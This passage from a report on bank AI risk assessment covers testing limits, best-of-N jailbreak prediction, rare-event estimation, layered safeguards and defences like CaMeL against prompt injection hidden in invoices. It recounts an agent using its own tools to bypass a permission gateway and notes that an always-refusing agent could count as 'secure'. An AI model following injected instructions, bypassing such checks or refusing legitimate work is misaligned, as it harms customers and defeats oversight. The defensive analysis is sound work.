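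An assessor can ask what those 29 million consist of. A long operating record of the same version, under comparable attack, would count. The supplier's reputation or a long validation file would be hard to convert into a number that large. Littlewood and Strigini found in 1993 that combining different kinds of evidence supports stronger claims than testing alone, but that for some real systems those claims still fell short by several orders of magnitude.

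### Attackers choose their attempts

All of these calculations assume that the trials resemble what the system will face in use. Littlewood and Strigini made this a condition of any prediction from test data, and noted that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. They had in mind ordinary differences between sites, but an attacker deliberately looks for conditions the trials did not cover.

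Suppose the payments agent makes a forbidden payment on one in a billion of the messages a test program might generate. A test of 30 million messages then has a 97% chance of finding no forbidden payments. If it finds none, the bank would claim a rate below 1 in 10 million, which is correct for messages from that program. But an attacker who finds one of the bad messages can send it every day, and it may work every time. The undetectable backdoor described earlier is the extreme case, because whoever holds the key knows which inputs to use.

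A constant *p* also can't describe attackers who learn from failures and sell what works. The chance of success might be close to zero for the first 600 attempts in a year and close to 1 for the remaining 400.

The agent changes too, and the supplier may well replace the language model during an 11-month test. The bank could run a hundred copies of the test in parallel and finish in three or four days, but it would have to repeat the test after every change to the model, its instructions or its tools.

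A bank can still get a defensible figure by sampling attackers instead of attacks. It hires separate teams, tells each how the defences work, and gives each the same budget and time. Each trial is then a whole campaign, including everything the team learns along the way, which is much closer to what the bank faces than a single attack. If 30 teams all fail, the bound gives at most a 9.5% chance of success for another team of the same kind. That is far above 1 in 10 million, and even 9.5% is too low if the teams all trained on the same published attacks.

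Certificates avoid sampling, but they cover only a specified set of inputs. Nobody has a useful way to specify the set of all sentences that might mislead an agent.

### Predicting what many attempts will achieve

Some attackers don't adapt much but send thousands of variations of one request, needing only one to work. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) predict the result of such an attack from a much smaller test in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They studied jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. Their measure, ASR@*N*, is the share of harmful requests on a list for which at least one of *N* attempts succeeds.

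Some requests are much easier to get through than others. If a single attempt works on a given request with probability θ, the request survives *N* attempts with probability (1 − θ)^*N*. Feng and colleagues assume that θ varies across requests according to a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. Averaging over the requests gives, for large *N*,

1 − ASR@*N* ≈ *C* × *N*^(−α)

where *C* depends on α and β but not on *N*. Dividing this by the same expression for a smaller test of *n* attempts removes *C* and leaves

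ASR@*N* ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@*n*) × (*n*/*N*)^α

To find α, testers make *n* attempts on every request, count the successes on each, and choose the α and β under which those counts would be most likely. A small α means that many requests are nearly immune, so the success rate climbs slowly. (One passage in the paper says that a small α makes risk grow rapidly, which is the reverse of what the formula implies.)

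Feng and colleagues tried this on 159 harmful requests, using all 12 combinations of three attack methods, two models and two automatic judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but its detailed results average 1.66.) A simpler method, which treats the observed success rate on each request as exact, was off by 12.04 points on average.

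The direction of the errors also matters to a bank. The new method predicted too low a success rate in nine of the 12 combinations and too high a rate in two. In the worst case it predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%.

Take a test in which attackers have broken 10% of the requests after 100 attempts each, with α = 0.3. For 10,000 attempts the formula gives

1 − 0.9 × (100/10,000)^0.3 ≈ 77%

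The simpler method would predict about 10%, because it assumes that a request that did not fail in 100 attempts can never fail. Treating all requests as equally hard would give 99.997%. The Beta model's prediction falls between these two, and the difference matters to a bank deciding how many attempts to allow.

Feng and colleagues' main tests stop at 1,000 attempts, so the 77% predicted for 10,000 is an extrapolation. The short formula is also inaccurate in this case. They found it accurate to within about 1% when β is below 2, as it usually was for the attacks they saw, but a 10% success rate after 100 attempts with α = 0.3 implies a β of about 238. Their correction for large β replaces *N* with *N* + β + (α − 1)/2, and *n* in the same way, which lowers the prediction to 68%.

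For a payments agent, the list would contain forbidden actions instead of harmful requests, much like FinVault's 107 vulnerabilities. The bank could estimate how many more of these actions attackers would get the agent to take if they made 1,000 attempts at each instead of eight. Each attack method needs its own α. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to spelling and capitalization succeeded less often than a trained attack program on the first attempt, but more often by the 15th.

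The method can't help with the claim of 1 in 10 million. It needs some successful attacks to estimate α, but if even a few test attacks in 100 succeed, the agent has already missed the target. If every count is zero, the data give almost no information about how fast the success rate will rise. The model also assumes that each attempt is independent of the last, so an attacker who learns from refusals may do better than it predicts.

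### Estimating failures too rare to see

Several papers from 2026 estimate rates that direct sampling would take far too long to measure. Most of them use importance sampling, which makes the failure artificially more common and then corrects the estimate for that change. Suppose an altered model fails in 10% of its outputs, and each of those failing outputs is 10,000 times less likely from the real model. The real model then fails at a rate of 0.1 / 10,000, or 1 in 100,000, and a tester can estimate this from a few hundred of the altered model's outputs.

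Reichherzer and colleagues start with a model before and after safety training. They reverse the change that training made to the model's word choices, and keep going until failures are common. They then measure how quickly the failure rate falls as they return towards the trained version, and extend that trend to estimate the trained version's failure rate. With about 1,000 checked outputs per measurement, 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. The others included one estimate about eight times too low and another five times too high.

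In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) break a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, if one in ten of a model's internal states passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on, the probability of passing seven thresholds is 1 in 10 million. They use this method to estimate how often random input makes a particular token the model's most likely output.

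In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) repeatedly rewrote the end of a story, favouring versions with an unusual property, and then corrected for this bias. This let them estimate probabilities orders of magnitude below what 4.2 million ordinary samples revealed. The properties were how hard the story was to read and how probable its text was, so the study did not involve an attacker.

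Nazeri and colleagues prove a minimum for the rate of harmful answers to one prompt instead of estimating the rate. They search the tree of possible answers, looking first where harmful ones seem likely, and add up the exact probabilities of the harmful answers they find. The true rate can't be lower than this sum.

| Method | What varies | What it measures | Tested on | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
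| Reichherzer and colleagues | The model's random choices on given prompts | Rate of a specified failure, down to about 1 in 100,000 | Short pieces of code from Qwen3-8B | Token probabilities from two versions |
| Parulekar and Liu | Input made of random tokens | Rate of one specified next token, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion | Models with one, two or four layers | The model's internal states |
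| Dorman and colleagues | The model's random choices, mostly on one prompt | Rate of stories with extreme readability or probability | An 8-million-parameter story model | Completions only |
| Nazeri and colleagues | The model's random choices on one prompt | Proven minimum rate of harmful answers | Llama and Phi-4 models | Token probabilities and internal states |

A proven minimum can refute a bank's claim that its intrusion probability is very low, but even a minimum of zero can't support that claim, because the true probability could be higher. In one of Nazeri and colleagues' experiments, the search showed that a small Llama model gave a harmful answer at least 6 times in 10 million. Ordinary sampling with the same computing budget found no harmful answers, which showed only that the rate was below about 5%. If a bank used an attack that outsiders could send and found a minimum of 6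 in 10 million for thefts from its whole payments system, it would know that the system missed the target of 1 in 10 million.

These methods are most useful for an attack that the bank already knows. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same malicious invoice can fail 99,999 times and then work. If a tester estimates its success rate at 1 in 100,000, an attacker who sends it 1,000 times has about a 1% chance of at least one success. Measuring that rate directly would take hundreds of thousands of trials. A bank that rents its model would often need the supplier to run the estimate, since most of the methods use token probabilities or internal states that a customer may not be able to see.

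None of the four covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Each starts with a definition of failure and either a fixed prompt or a fixed way of generating input. Even on known prompts, importance sampling can miss kinds of failure that the altered model doesn't produce. In one of Reichherzer and colleagues' coding tasks, the altered model wrote none of the faulty programs that the real model sometimes wrote, and importance sampling estimated the failure rate at about 1/77 of its measured value. Their trend-based estimate for the same task was only 31% too high.

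Parulekar and Liu say that their estimates are not certified bounds on harmful behaviour "under arbitrary deployment prompts". Random tokens could in principle spell out any future attack. But if a program picked tokens uniformly at random from the 48,262 that their models use, a particular 20-token instruction would come up about once in 10⁹⁴ inputs, while an attacker who has thought of it can enter it on the first try.

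## Designing the system so that one failure is not enough

Testing alone is very unlikely to show that attackers fool a payments agent less than once in 10 million attempts. A bank can also design the system so that a thief must defeat several safeguards to steal one payment. Suppose the invented bank has three: the agent's own refusal to follow malicious instructions, a separate fraud model that scores each payment, and fixed rules on payees and amounts.

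### Three safeguards and one stolen credential

If each of three safeguards misses 1 attack in 100, and the misses are independent, all three miss 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of attacks, or 1 in a million. With 1,000 attempts a year, the annual chance of at least one theft is about 1 in 1,000, which is still ten times the target.

A common-cause failure is one event that defeats several safeguards at once. For example, a thief with a stolen administrator credential might be able to rewrite the agent's instructions, raise the fraud model's threshold and add a payee to the approved list. Let *c* be the share of attempts in which such an event defeats everything, and let *a*, *f* and *r* be the shares that the agent, the fraud model and the rules miss the rest of the time. One attempt succeeds with probability

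*p* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *a* × *f* × *r*

and the chance of at least one success in the year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^1,000.

| Common-cause failures (*c*) | Each safeguard misses | Chance of a theft in the year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 0.1% |
| 1 attempt in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 63% |
| 2 attempts in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 2.1% |
| 5 attempts in 100 million | 1 in 270 | 0.01% (the target) |

In the third row, *c* is 20 times as large as the product of the three miss rates. Adding a fourth independent safeguard that also misses 1 in 100 would cut the yearly chance only from 2.1% to 2.0%, while halving *c* would cut it to 1.1%. The bank therefore has to reduce *c* to below 1 in 10 million first, and then reduce the product.

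A stolen credential keeps working until somebody revokes it, but the formula treats each attempt as a new chance of having one. It is more natural to estimate the chance that a thief steals and uses a credential during the year, which has to be below 1 in 10,000. Even assuming that only one break-in in 100 led to a theft, the earlier estimate was about 0.09% a year, nine times too high.

To reduce this risk, the bank can make sure that no single credential controls all three safeguards. It can require two people to approve each change to the rules, and delay the change by a day while it notifies staff who did not request it. The safeguards should also run on separate machines. But if staff reach all of those machines through the same login system, a thief who controls that system can still get into all of them.

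### Why safeguards miss the same attacks

Safeguards that share no credential can also fail together, because some attacks are hard for all of them to detect. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes experiments in which separately developed programs did not fail independently. The chance that two such programs both fail is the product of their failure rates plus a covariance, which an assessor seldom knows. The covariance measures how far the cases that are hard for one program are also hard for the other.

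Suppose that 1% of attacks on the payments agent come from careful thieves who imitate the customer's normal payments. Each safeguard misses half of these attacks and about 0.5% of all others, so it still misses about 1 in 100 overall. But about 1 attack in 800 (0.01 × 0.5³) now gets past all three safeguards, which is 1,250 times the rate of 1 in 1,000,000 for independent safeguards. Nearly all the attacks that get past all three come from the careful thieves.

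A bank can look for this overlap by running the same attacks against each safeguard separately. If each of two safeguards misses 100 of 10,000 attacks and their failures are independent, about one attack should get past both. If the same 40 attacks get past both, the safeguards share a weakness. A result close to one does not rule out a shared weakness, because real attackers may find one that the test attacks did not.

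Safeguards that use different information are less likely to miss the same attacks, so a second language model that reads the same invoice as the agent is a poor choice of safeguard. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping raw outside text away from any model that makes security decisions.

### A safeguard that may have no faults

A short set of fixed rules, unlike the agent or the fraud model, might contain no faults. Littlewood and Rushby, prompted by the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, worked out how much this possibility reduces the risk of system failure. The reactor had two protection systems, either of which could shut it down. The main one had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults, while the backup was hard-wired and much simpler.

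They describe the complex system, channel A, by the probability *P*_A that it fails on one demand. They describe the simple one, channel B, by the probability *P*_B that it contains any fault that could ever make it fail, and they call it "possibly perfect". In the payments system, A would be the agent and the fraud model together, and B would be the fixed rules.

A theft requires A to miss the attack, which has probability *P*_A, and B to have a fault, which has probability *P*_B. Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that a faulty B fails whenever A does. If we know both probabilities, A's failure doesn't change the probability that B has a fault, because the fault is there or not regardless of the attack. The chance of theft is therefore at most *P*_A × *P*_B. We can't simply multiply the failure probabilities of two safeguards that both sometimes fail.

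An assessor may still have doubts that affect both channels. If A does badly in tests, for instance, perhaps the developers misunderstood what the whole system was for. Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability *C* for faults common to both, which gives

chance of failure per demand ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*_A × *P*_B

Their example uses 1 in 100,000 for *C*, 1 in 1,000 for *P*_A and 1 in 100 for *P*_B, which gives about 2 in 100,000. Half of that comes from *C*, which they think may be hard to reduce further. They report that UK assessors commonly refuse to accept claims of a probability below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 for any system.

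If each attempt had an independent 2 in 100,000 chance, the yearly chance would be 2%, as in the earlier table. But a fault in the rules is either there all year or absent all year, and so is a shared misunderstanding. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, point out that the chance of any number of failures over any period can't exceed the chance that the program is faulty. With Littlewood and Rushby's assumptions, the limit for a year of 1,000 attempts is about

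*C* + *P*_B × [1 − (1 − *P*_A)^1,000]

The table shows this limit with *C* at 1 in 100,000. It leaves out stolen credentials, which the bank has to add separately.

| Agent and fraud model both miss | Chance that the rules are faulty | Yearly limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 attack in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.63% |
| 1 attack in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0105% |
| 1 attack in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002% |
| Every attack | 1 in 10,000 | 0.011% |

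Even if the agent and the fraud model stop no attacks, as in the last row, the system almost meets the 0.01% target. This matters because nobody can say how well a language model will resist next year's attacks. The bank would instead be relying on a claim about a small program, and that claim doesn't depend on a forecast of how many attacks there will be.

### What can be proved about a payment rule

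Bertolino and Strigini think a claim that a program is perfect can be plausible, say with more than 90% probability, in two situations. In one, the program does something very simple, such as comparing a sensor reading with a threshold, and people have checked it thoroughly. In the other, the claim covers only one kind of failure, and a formal proof rules it out.

A payment rule could qualify on both counts. For example:

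> Release a payment only if the payee is on the customer's approved list and the day's total, including this payment, is at most £500.

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program obeys a precisely stated rule for every possible input, so the bank doesn't have to sample payments or guess what attackers will try. The bank can't use it to show that a language model does what the customer wants, because nobody can write that requirement precisely enough for a proof.

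The proof covers only the written statement, under the conditions it assumes. If it assumes that payments are processed one at a time, it may not reveal that two £400 payments can arrive together and both pass before the software updates the day's total. A thief could also send £500 just before midnight and £500 just after without breaking the rule. Realistic tests are therefore worthwhile even for a verified program. Bertolino and Strigini mention the Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance system had a defect that was certain to cause the loss of the mission and that one realistic test would have revealed.

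Any particular value for *P*_B is hard to justify. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 credible, but acknowledge that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) proposes using the record of earlier, similar systems. If a bank had written 50 comparable rules and none had been faulty, the zero-failure bound would support only the claim that *P*_B is below 5.8%. A claim of 1 in 10,000 would also have to rely on the proof and on expert judgement.

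### Limiting what the agent can do

Simple rules work best when the agent has little power. Under the principle of least privilege, each component gets only the access its task requires. An agent that answers questions about balances doesn't need a payment tool, and one that pays bills may need only to draft payments for a separate system to check and send.

The agent must also have no way to bypass that system. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks each tool call and runs on a machine for which the agent has no credentials. When testers left the agent software's own tools switched on, the model used those instead of going through the gateway. An attacker who takes full control of the gateway's machine also defeats the design.

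A list of approved payees blocks most attempts to send money to a stranger. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Kodathala's gateway blocked all seven tool calls that attackers had induced. It also blocked one legitimate payment because the customer had never paid that person before. The test was small, but the result is plausible because such a list excludes legitimate new payees as well as thieves. The list offers no protection if the agent can add payees to it.

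Caps reduce the size of a theft more than its likelihood, although a low cap may make an attack unprofitable. The bank needs a cap on the total the agent can send in an hour across all accounts, as well as a cap for each customer. Otherwise, a thief who finds a message that works on 1,000 customers, each with a £500 cap, can take £500,000.

Delaying payments gives people time to notice a theft. Suppose the bank holds each payment to a new payee for 24 hours and alerts the customer through its app. If customers notice and cancel nine out of ten fraudulent payments, the chance that an attempted theft succeeds falls by a factor of ten. A refund after the money has gone reduces the loss but doesn't change the probability in the bank's claim, which is the probability that money leaves the account. The bank can let the agent make easily reversible transfers immediately, such as those between a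 customer's own accounts, and delay the rest.

### Approval by a person

For a riskier payment, the bank can ask the customer or an employee to approve it through a separate channel that the agent can't write to. The protection this gives depends heavily on exactly what the person approves. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses computer-checked proofs to compare 25 small example agents. In one, the user's approval lets the agent send its next message with any content. An injected instruction makes the agent use that approval to send private data, and the system then blocks the message that the user meant to approve.

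In another example, the approval covers the exact content of the reply. An attacker who sees only the messages then learns nothing extra, but one who can also time them may learn whether the private data matches the approved reply. A bank should likewise ask the customer to approve "£240 to this account", with the details taken from the payment instruction, rather than "the plumber's bill" as the agent describes it.

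*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) warns that frequent approval requests can cause fatigue, and that attackers can also deceive the approver. Suppose an employee checks 400 of the agent's payments a day, or 100,000 in a working year. If attackers got the agent to request two forbidden payments a year, the employee would see one about every six months, and few people would still be reading carefully by then.

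The bank can ask for approval only when the payee is new or the amount is large. If that covers 2% of payments, the employee checks eight a day. The bank can also add test payments that look fraudulent and count how many the employee stops.

Another drawback of asking customers to approve more payments is that swindlers may talk them into approving some of the thefts. The bank's security claim doesn't count those thefts, so its figure would improve while customers lost just as much.

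### Keeping outside text away from the planner

The designs above limit the damage after an attacker has fooled the agent. CaMeL, a design from 2025, instead prevents outside text from choosing the agent's actions. It uses two language models and an interpreter, a program that carries out the steps of another program. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. For the plumber's invoice with a hidden instruction to send £1 to a second account, the steps would be:

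1. The "privileged" model sees the customer's request and the tool descriptions, but not the invoice. It writes a short program to read the file, extract the account number and amount, and make one payment.
2. The interpreter runs the program and opens the invoice.
3. The "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the account number and amount.
4. The interpreter has recorded that both values came from an outside file. It checks them against the bank's policy before it calls the payment tool.

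The hidden line can't cause an extra £1 payment, because the program contains only one payment. It could still make the quarantined model return the thief's account number, and so could an invoice with a false account number printed on it. The policy in step 4 has to prevent this, for instance by requiring that any account number from a document belong to an approved payee.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without any such policies, on a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. The remaining successes all occurred when one agent put outside text into its instructions to another, which then treated the text as trusted. In the banking tasks, one agent reads files and another sends payments, so the first has to pass an invoice's details to the second.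 An extended version, multi-CaMeL, passes outside values through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planner can't read, and no attack on it succeeded.

These averages make the benefit look more uniform than it was. CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.5 had resisted all 949 attacks without it. The attacks were also fixed in advance. CaMeL's structure is stronger evidence for it, because injected text cannot add a step to the program if the interpreter has no faults. But a claim that one kind of failure is impossible is harder to believe for an interpreter than for a payment limit, because an interpreter is much more complicated.

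Other designs trade security against usefulness in different ways. Costa and colleagues' FIDES system labels data by trustworthiness and confidentiality, and uses fixed policies to block risky actions that depend on untrusted data. *AgentVisor* (2026) audits the agent's actions and gives it a chance to correct a violation. *Twin Agent* (2026) lets one agent explore outside text and send only short hints to another that acts. Changing how much the hints may contain shifts the balance between security and usefulness, but the design has no formal guarantee.

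| Design | Attacks that succeeded | Effect on honest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL in every agent | 0.2% | 21.6 percentage points fewer completed |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 24.8 percentage points fewer completed |
| FIDES, with policies | None | 8% more completed than with a basic planner, using GPT-4o |
| AgentVisor | 0.65% | 1.45% average decrease in usefulness |

The table can't show which design is best. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, notes that studies of these defences use different agents, attacks and definitions of success. Even the two CaMeL rows combine attack results from one test with task results from another. FIDES's result also depends on its policies, since it allowed practical attacks without them.

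### What honest customers pay for it

Every safeguard that can stop a payment will sometimes stop a legitimate one. If three safeguards each independently block 1% of legitimate payments, together they block about 3%, or 297 a day if there are 10,000 legitimate payments daily.

False alarms can also do more harm than the failure they guard against. Littlewood and Rushby describe a 1997 American Airlines flight on which a monitor classified the aircraft's rapid rolling as physically implausible and reset part of the electronics. The rolling was real because the aircraft had stalled, and the pilots lost their main instrument displays while trying to recover. If a bank automatically froze all payments whenever the agent behaved oddly, attackers would have an easy way to stop its customers from paying anyone.

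Designs like CaMeL also leave some legitimate tasks unfinished. With the two strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 13.4 percentage points. Those tasks weren't from banking, so the reduction at a bank could be quite different. If an agent handling 10,000 requests a day passed 1,340 more to staff, at £4 each, the extra cost would be almost £2 million a year. A list of approved payees or a cap costs far less to run, which is a good reason to start with those.

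Formal proofs also take skilled work. Dongol's theory and examples come to about 31,600 lines. A proof about one payment rule would be much shorter, but the bank would have to check it again whenever the rule or the software around it changed.

### When the rules leave out the attack

A system can enforce its rules perfectly and still allow a theft, because the rules may permit it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks an agent's actions against written rules. The tool's guarantee does not cover unsafe actions that the rules permit. One example rule in the paper blocks an outgoing message if it depends on untrusted text and contains secret data. The same rule applied to a bank's payments would not stop a £240 transfer to a thief, because the transfer need not contain any secrets.

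Dongol's proofs have a similar gap for a bank. They cover information leaks, but not attacks that make an agent act without leaking anything, and many thefts would work this way. An agent that refuses every request would also count as secure, so the bank has to test separately whether the agent still does its job.

A dishonest plumber could send a second invoice for work the customer has already paid for. He is on the approved list, the amount is under the cap, and the fraud model's data includes earlier payments from the customer to him. If the agent pays him without asking the customer, all three safeguards have failed together, with no stolen credential or fault in the code.

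Littlewood and Rushby recommend monitoring the outcome that matters for safety instead of checking whether each component meets its own specification. Their example is an Airbus A340 that lost two engines in 2005 because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate monitor could detect low fuel, but another computer discarded its warning unless both fuel-control computers had failed. A monitor that checked the distribution of fuel between the tanks could have raised the alarm much earlier.

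For the payments agent, the corresponding check is whether each payment matches something the customer asked for and still owes. A bank can check part of this by comparing each payment with the customer's original request and with invoices already paid. To find gaps in the rules, the bank can ask testers to try to take money from a test account without breaking any rule.

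## How banks assess and accept the risk that remains

Even a well-designed payments agent may send money to a thief. Residual risk is the likelihood and size of the losses that remain after a bank has accounted for its safeguards. Someone has to estimate that risk, and a person with enough authority has to decide whether the bank can accept it.

### Who does what

| Step | Who does it | Result |
|---|---|---|
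| List the model and rank its importance | Model owner | An inventory entry with a named person |
| Rate the risk before safeguards | Model owner, challenged by independent validators | An estimate of what attackers could do if nothing stopped them |
| Test the safeguards | Security team and validators | Attack success rates, penetration-test findings, times from drills |
| Rate what remains | Validators and risk department | A frequency and a range of losses |
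| Compare it with the board's tolerance | Risk committee | A finding that the risk is inside or outside the limit |
| Accept, reduce, insure or withdraw | A senior executive, or the board for the largest risks | A signed decision with conditions and an expiry date |

The model owner is the manager whose business relies on the model, such as the head of payments. That manager usually wants the model to go live, so the validators should report to someone else. Internal audit checks the whole procedure. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, it evaluates whether the validators' work is rigorous and whether staff follow the bank's policies, generally without repeating the validation itself. The board should set its risk tolerance before it sees any estimate of the risk, because otherwise it may be tempted to pick a limit just above the estimate.

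The US guidance ranks models by their purpose and by how much business depends on their output. Staff may do little more than list a model the bank considers immaterial and watch it for changes, which can leave a security gap. For example, a model that copies invoice details into a form might rank low because it moves no money, but an attacker has good reason to target it if the payments agent reads that form. The inventory should therefore record where each model's output goes.

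Assessors also need to check what a bank means by "inherent risk". Most risk managers use the term for the risk before safeguards are applied, but in the US guidance it means the risk that comes from a model's assumptions, complexity and data.

The inventory entry for an agent has to cover more than the language model. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's *Response to Consultation*, a comment on draft guidance from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), lists instructions, tools, credentials, memory, spending limits and points where a person approves an action. The company has a commercial interest in promoting its own standard for AI agents, but it is right that assessing the language model alone can't show whether the bank controls the agent. The Cyber Risk Institute's *Response to Consultation* suggests listing every component, so that a bank can quickly find which systems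 use a compromised one. It also warns about AI tools that employees use without approval, which the inventory is unlikely to contain.

Suppose 1 attack in 100 succeeds against the invented bank's agent. With 1,000 serious attempts a year and no other safeguards, the bank would lose money about ten times a year. With the fraud model and the fixed rules in place, and allowing for events that defeat every safeguard at once, the earlier estimate was about a 2% chance of theft a year, or one theft every 50 years. The bank is relying on these additional safeguards for a 500-fold reduction, so they deserve most of the testing.

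The 2% is also 200 times the bank's target of 1 in 10,000. A residual-risk assessment has to use the figure that the evidence supports, even if it misses the target.

### A checklist with 230 objectives

On 19 February 2026, the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which gives banks a new checklist for their safeguards (ZwillGen, *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services*, 2026). The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations, developed the framework as an extension of NIST's general framework for AI risk. More than 100 financial organisations took part in developing it.

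KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), by consultants who contributed to the framework, describes the framework's four parts. A questionnaire places an organisation in one of four stages of AI adoption. A matrix links risks to 230 control objectives, which are policies, processes or practical steps. A guidebook explains how to use both, and a reference guide gives sample controls for each objective, with examples of evidence that the controls work. Of the 230 objectives, 81 concern governance, 47 identifying risks, 59 measuring them and 43 responding to them.

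Only 21 objectives apply at the "Initial" stage, while all 230 apply at the "Embedded" stage, so a bank's answers to the questionnaire matter a lot. A small bank whose only AI is a payments agent from a supplier could fit several stages. It has no models of its own and uses AI in one isolated place, which suggests an early stage. But the agent makes autonomous decisions with sensitive data, which KPMG lists under the last stage. FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* warns that the answers are subjective and that a bank that underrates itself may miss essential controls, so it recommends leaning towards the later stage. That is sound advice here, because using little other AI doesn't make the bank's payments agent a less attractive target.

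The framework is voluntary (Illinois Lawyer Now, 2026), but ZwillGen expects it to become an important reference in examinations and audits. The framework cites the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on models, which the regulators replaced two months after the framework came out.

KPMG also points out that the framework is not a risk assessment, so a bank still has to estimate how often attackers will succeed and how much they will take.

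### How a colour-coded matrix can rank risks wrongly

Many organisations make that estimate with a risk matrix, which has bands of likelihood on one side and bands of loss on the other. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) attributes their popularity to their simplicity, their traffic-light colours and decades of use. A small one might look like this:

| Yearly chance | Loss under €1 million | €1 million to €10 million | Over €10 million |
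|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | Amber | Red | Red |
| 1% to 10% | Green | Amber | Red |
| Under 1% | Green | Green | Amber |

Suppose a bank rates one risk red and another amber. The red risk has a 2% yearly chance of an €11 million loss, so its expected loss is €220,000 a year. The amber risk has a 9% yearly chance of a €9 million loss, so its expected loss is €810,000 a year. If the bank dealt with red risks first, it would start with the risk whose expected loss is about a quarter as large. The same amber cell also includes a 1.1% yearly chance of a €1.1 million loss. That is an expected loss of €12,100 a year, about 67 times smaller than the other amber risk's.

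Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, described these problems in general terms. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. He also showed that matrices can be "worse than useless" when frequent risks tend to cause small losses and rare ones large losses. Suppose, for example, that a bank's matrix has only two bands for probability and two for loss. The bank rates a risk as medium if its probability is above 50% or its loss is above €5 million, and as low if neither is true.

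| Risk | Yearly chance | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen cards | 60% | €1.5 million | €0.9 million | Medium |
| Forged loan applications | 40% | €3.5 million | €1.4 million | Low |
| Break-in at a supplier | 15% | €6 million | €0.9 million | Medium |

The matrix ranks the largest risk last, below stolen cards, whereas a coin toss would rank it above them half the time. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through Cox's proof, explains that a matrix can also misrank risks whose frequency and size are unrelated, but that errors are more likely when frequent losses tend to be small and rare ones large. Banks often see this pattern, since they suffer small card frauds every day and large thefts rarely.

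Some banks number the likelihood and impact bands from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers, which adds another error. If each band is ten times the one below it, a risk with likelihood 1 and impact 5 is ten times as large as a risk with likelihood 2 and impact 3. But their scores are 5 and 6, so the larger risk gets the lower score.

How much this matters in practice is less clear. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu tested Cox's concern in 2015 on records of infections from blood transfusions, where the worst harms were also the rarest. They confirmed that the problem exists but found its practical effect limited, and advised against relying on a matrix alone to make decisions. A bank with 300 models can reasonably use a matrix to decide which 20 need a proper risk calculation.

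The payments agent is a good candidate for one, because its colour depends on which loss figure the assessor uses. It has a 2% chance of a theft each year. If the median theft costs €2 million but a few cost far more, the average can exceed €10 million. The assessor would then rate the agent amber using the median loss but red using the average.

### Multiplying frequency by loss

Enríquez (2025), in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, complains that risk managers impose heat maps on a field that already measures its models in numbers. He draws on FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a widely used quantitative method. FAIR splits a risk into how often a loss happens and how large it is, then splits the frequency again:

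thefts a year = attempts a year × chance that an attempt succeeds = 1,000 × 0.00002 = 0.02

For the size, the assessor chooses a curve of possible losses. The bank, which reports in euros, thinks a theft would cost €2 million in the middle case and that 95% of thefts would cost less than €40 million. It uses a lognormal curve, which means that the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. This suits losses that are mostly moderate and occasionally enormous. On a bell curve, the 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is

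σ = ln(40 / 2) / 1.645 = 1.82

The chance that a theft costs more than €10 million is then

1 − Φ(ln(10 / 2) / 1.82) = 1 − Φ(0.88) ≈ 19%

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Multiplying by the 2% frequency gives about a 0.4% chance a year of losing over €10 million, or once in 265 years. If the frequency could be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%, the answer runs from about 0.1% to 0.9%.

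The average theft costs €10.5 million, over five times the median, because a few huge losses raise the average. The expected loss is about €210,000 a year, but the bank loses nothing in 98 years out of 100.

A bank with dozens of such scenarios would simulate 100,000 or more years, draw thefts and losses at random for each, and count the years in which total losses exceeded €10 million.

### Where the inputs come from

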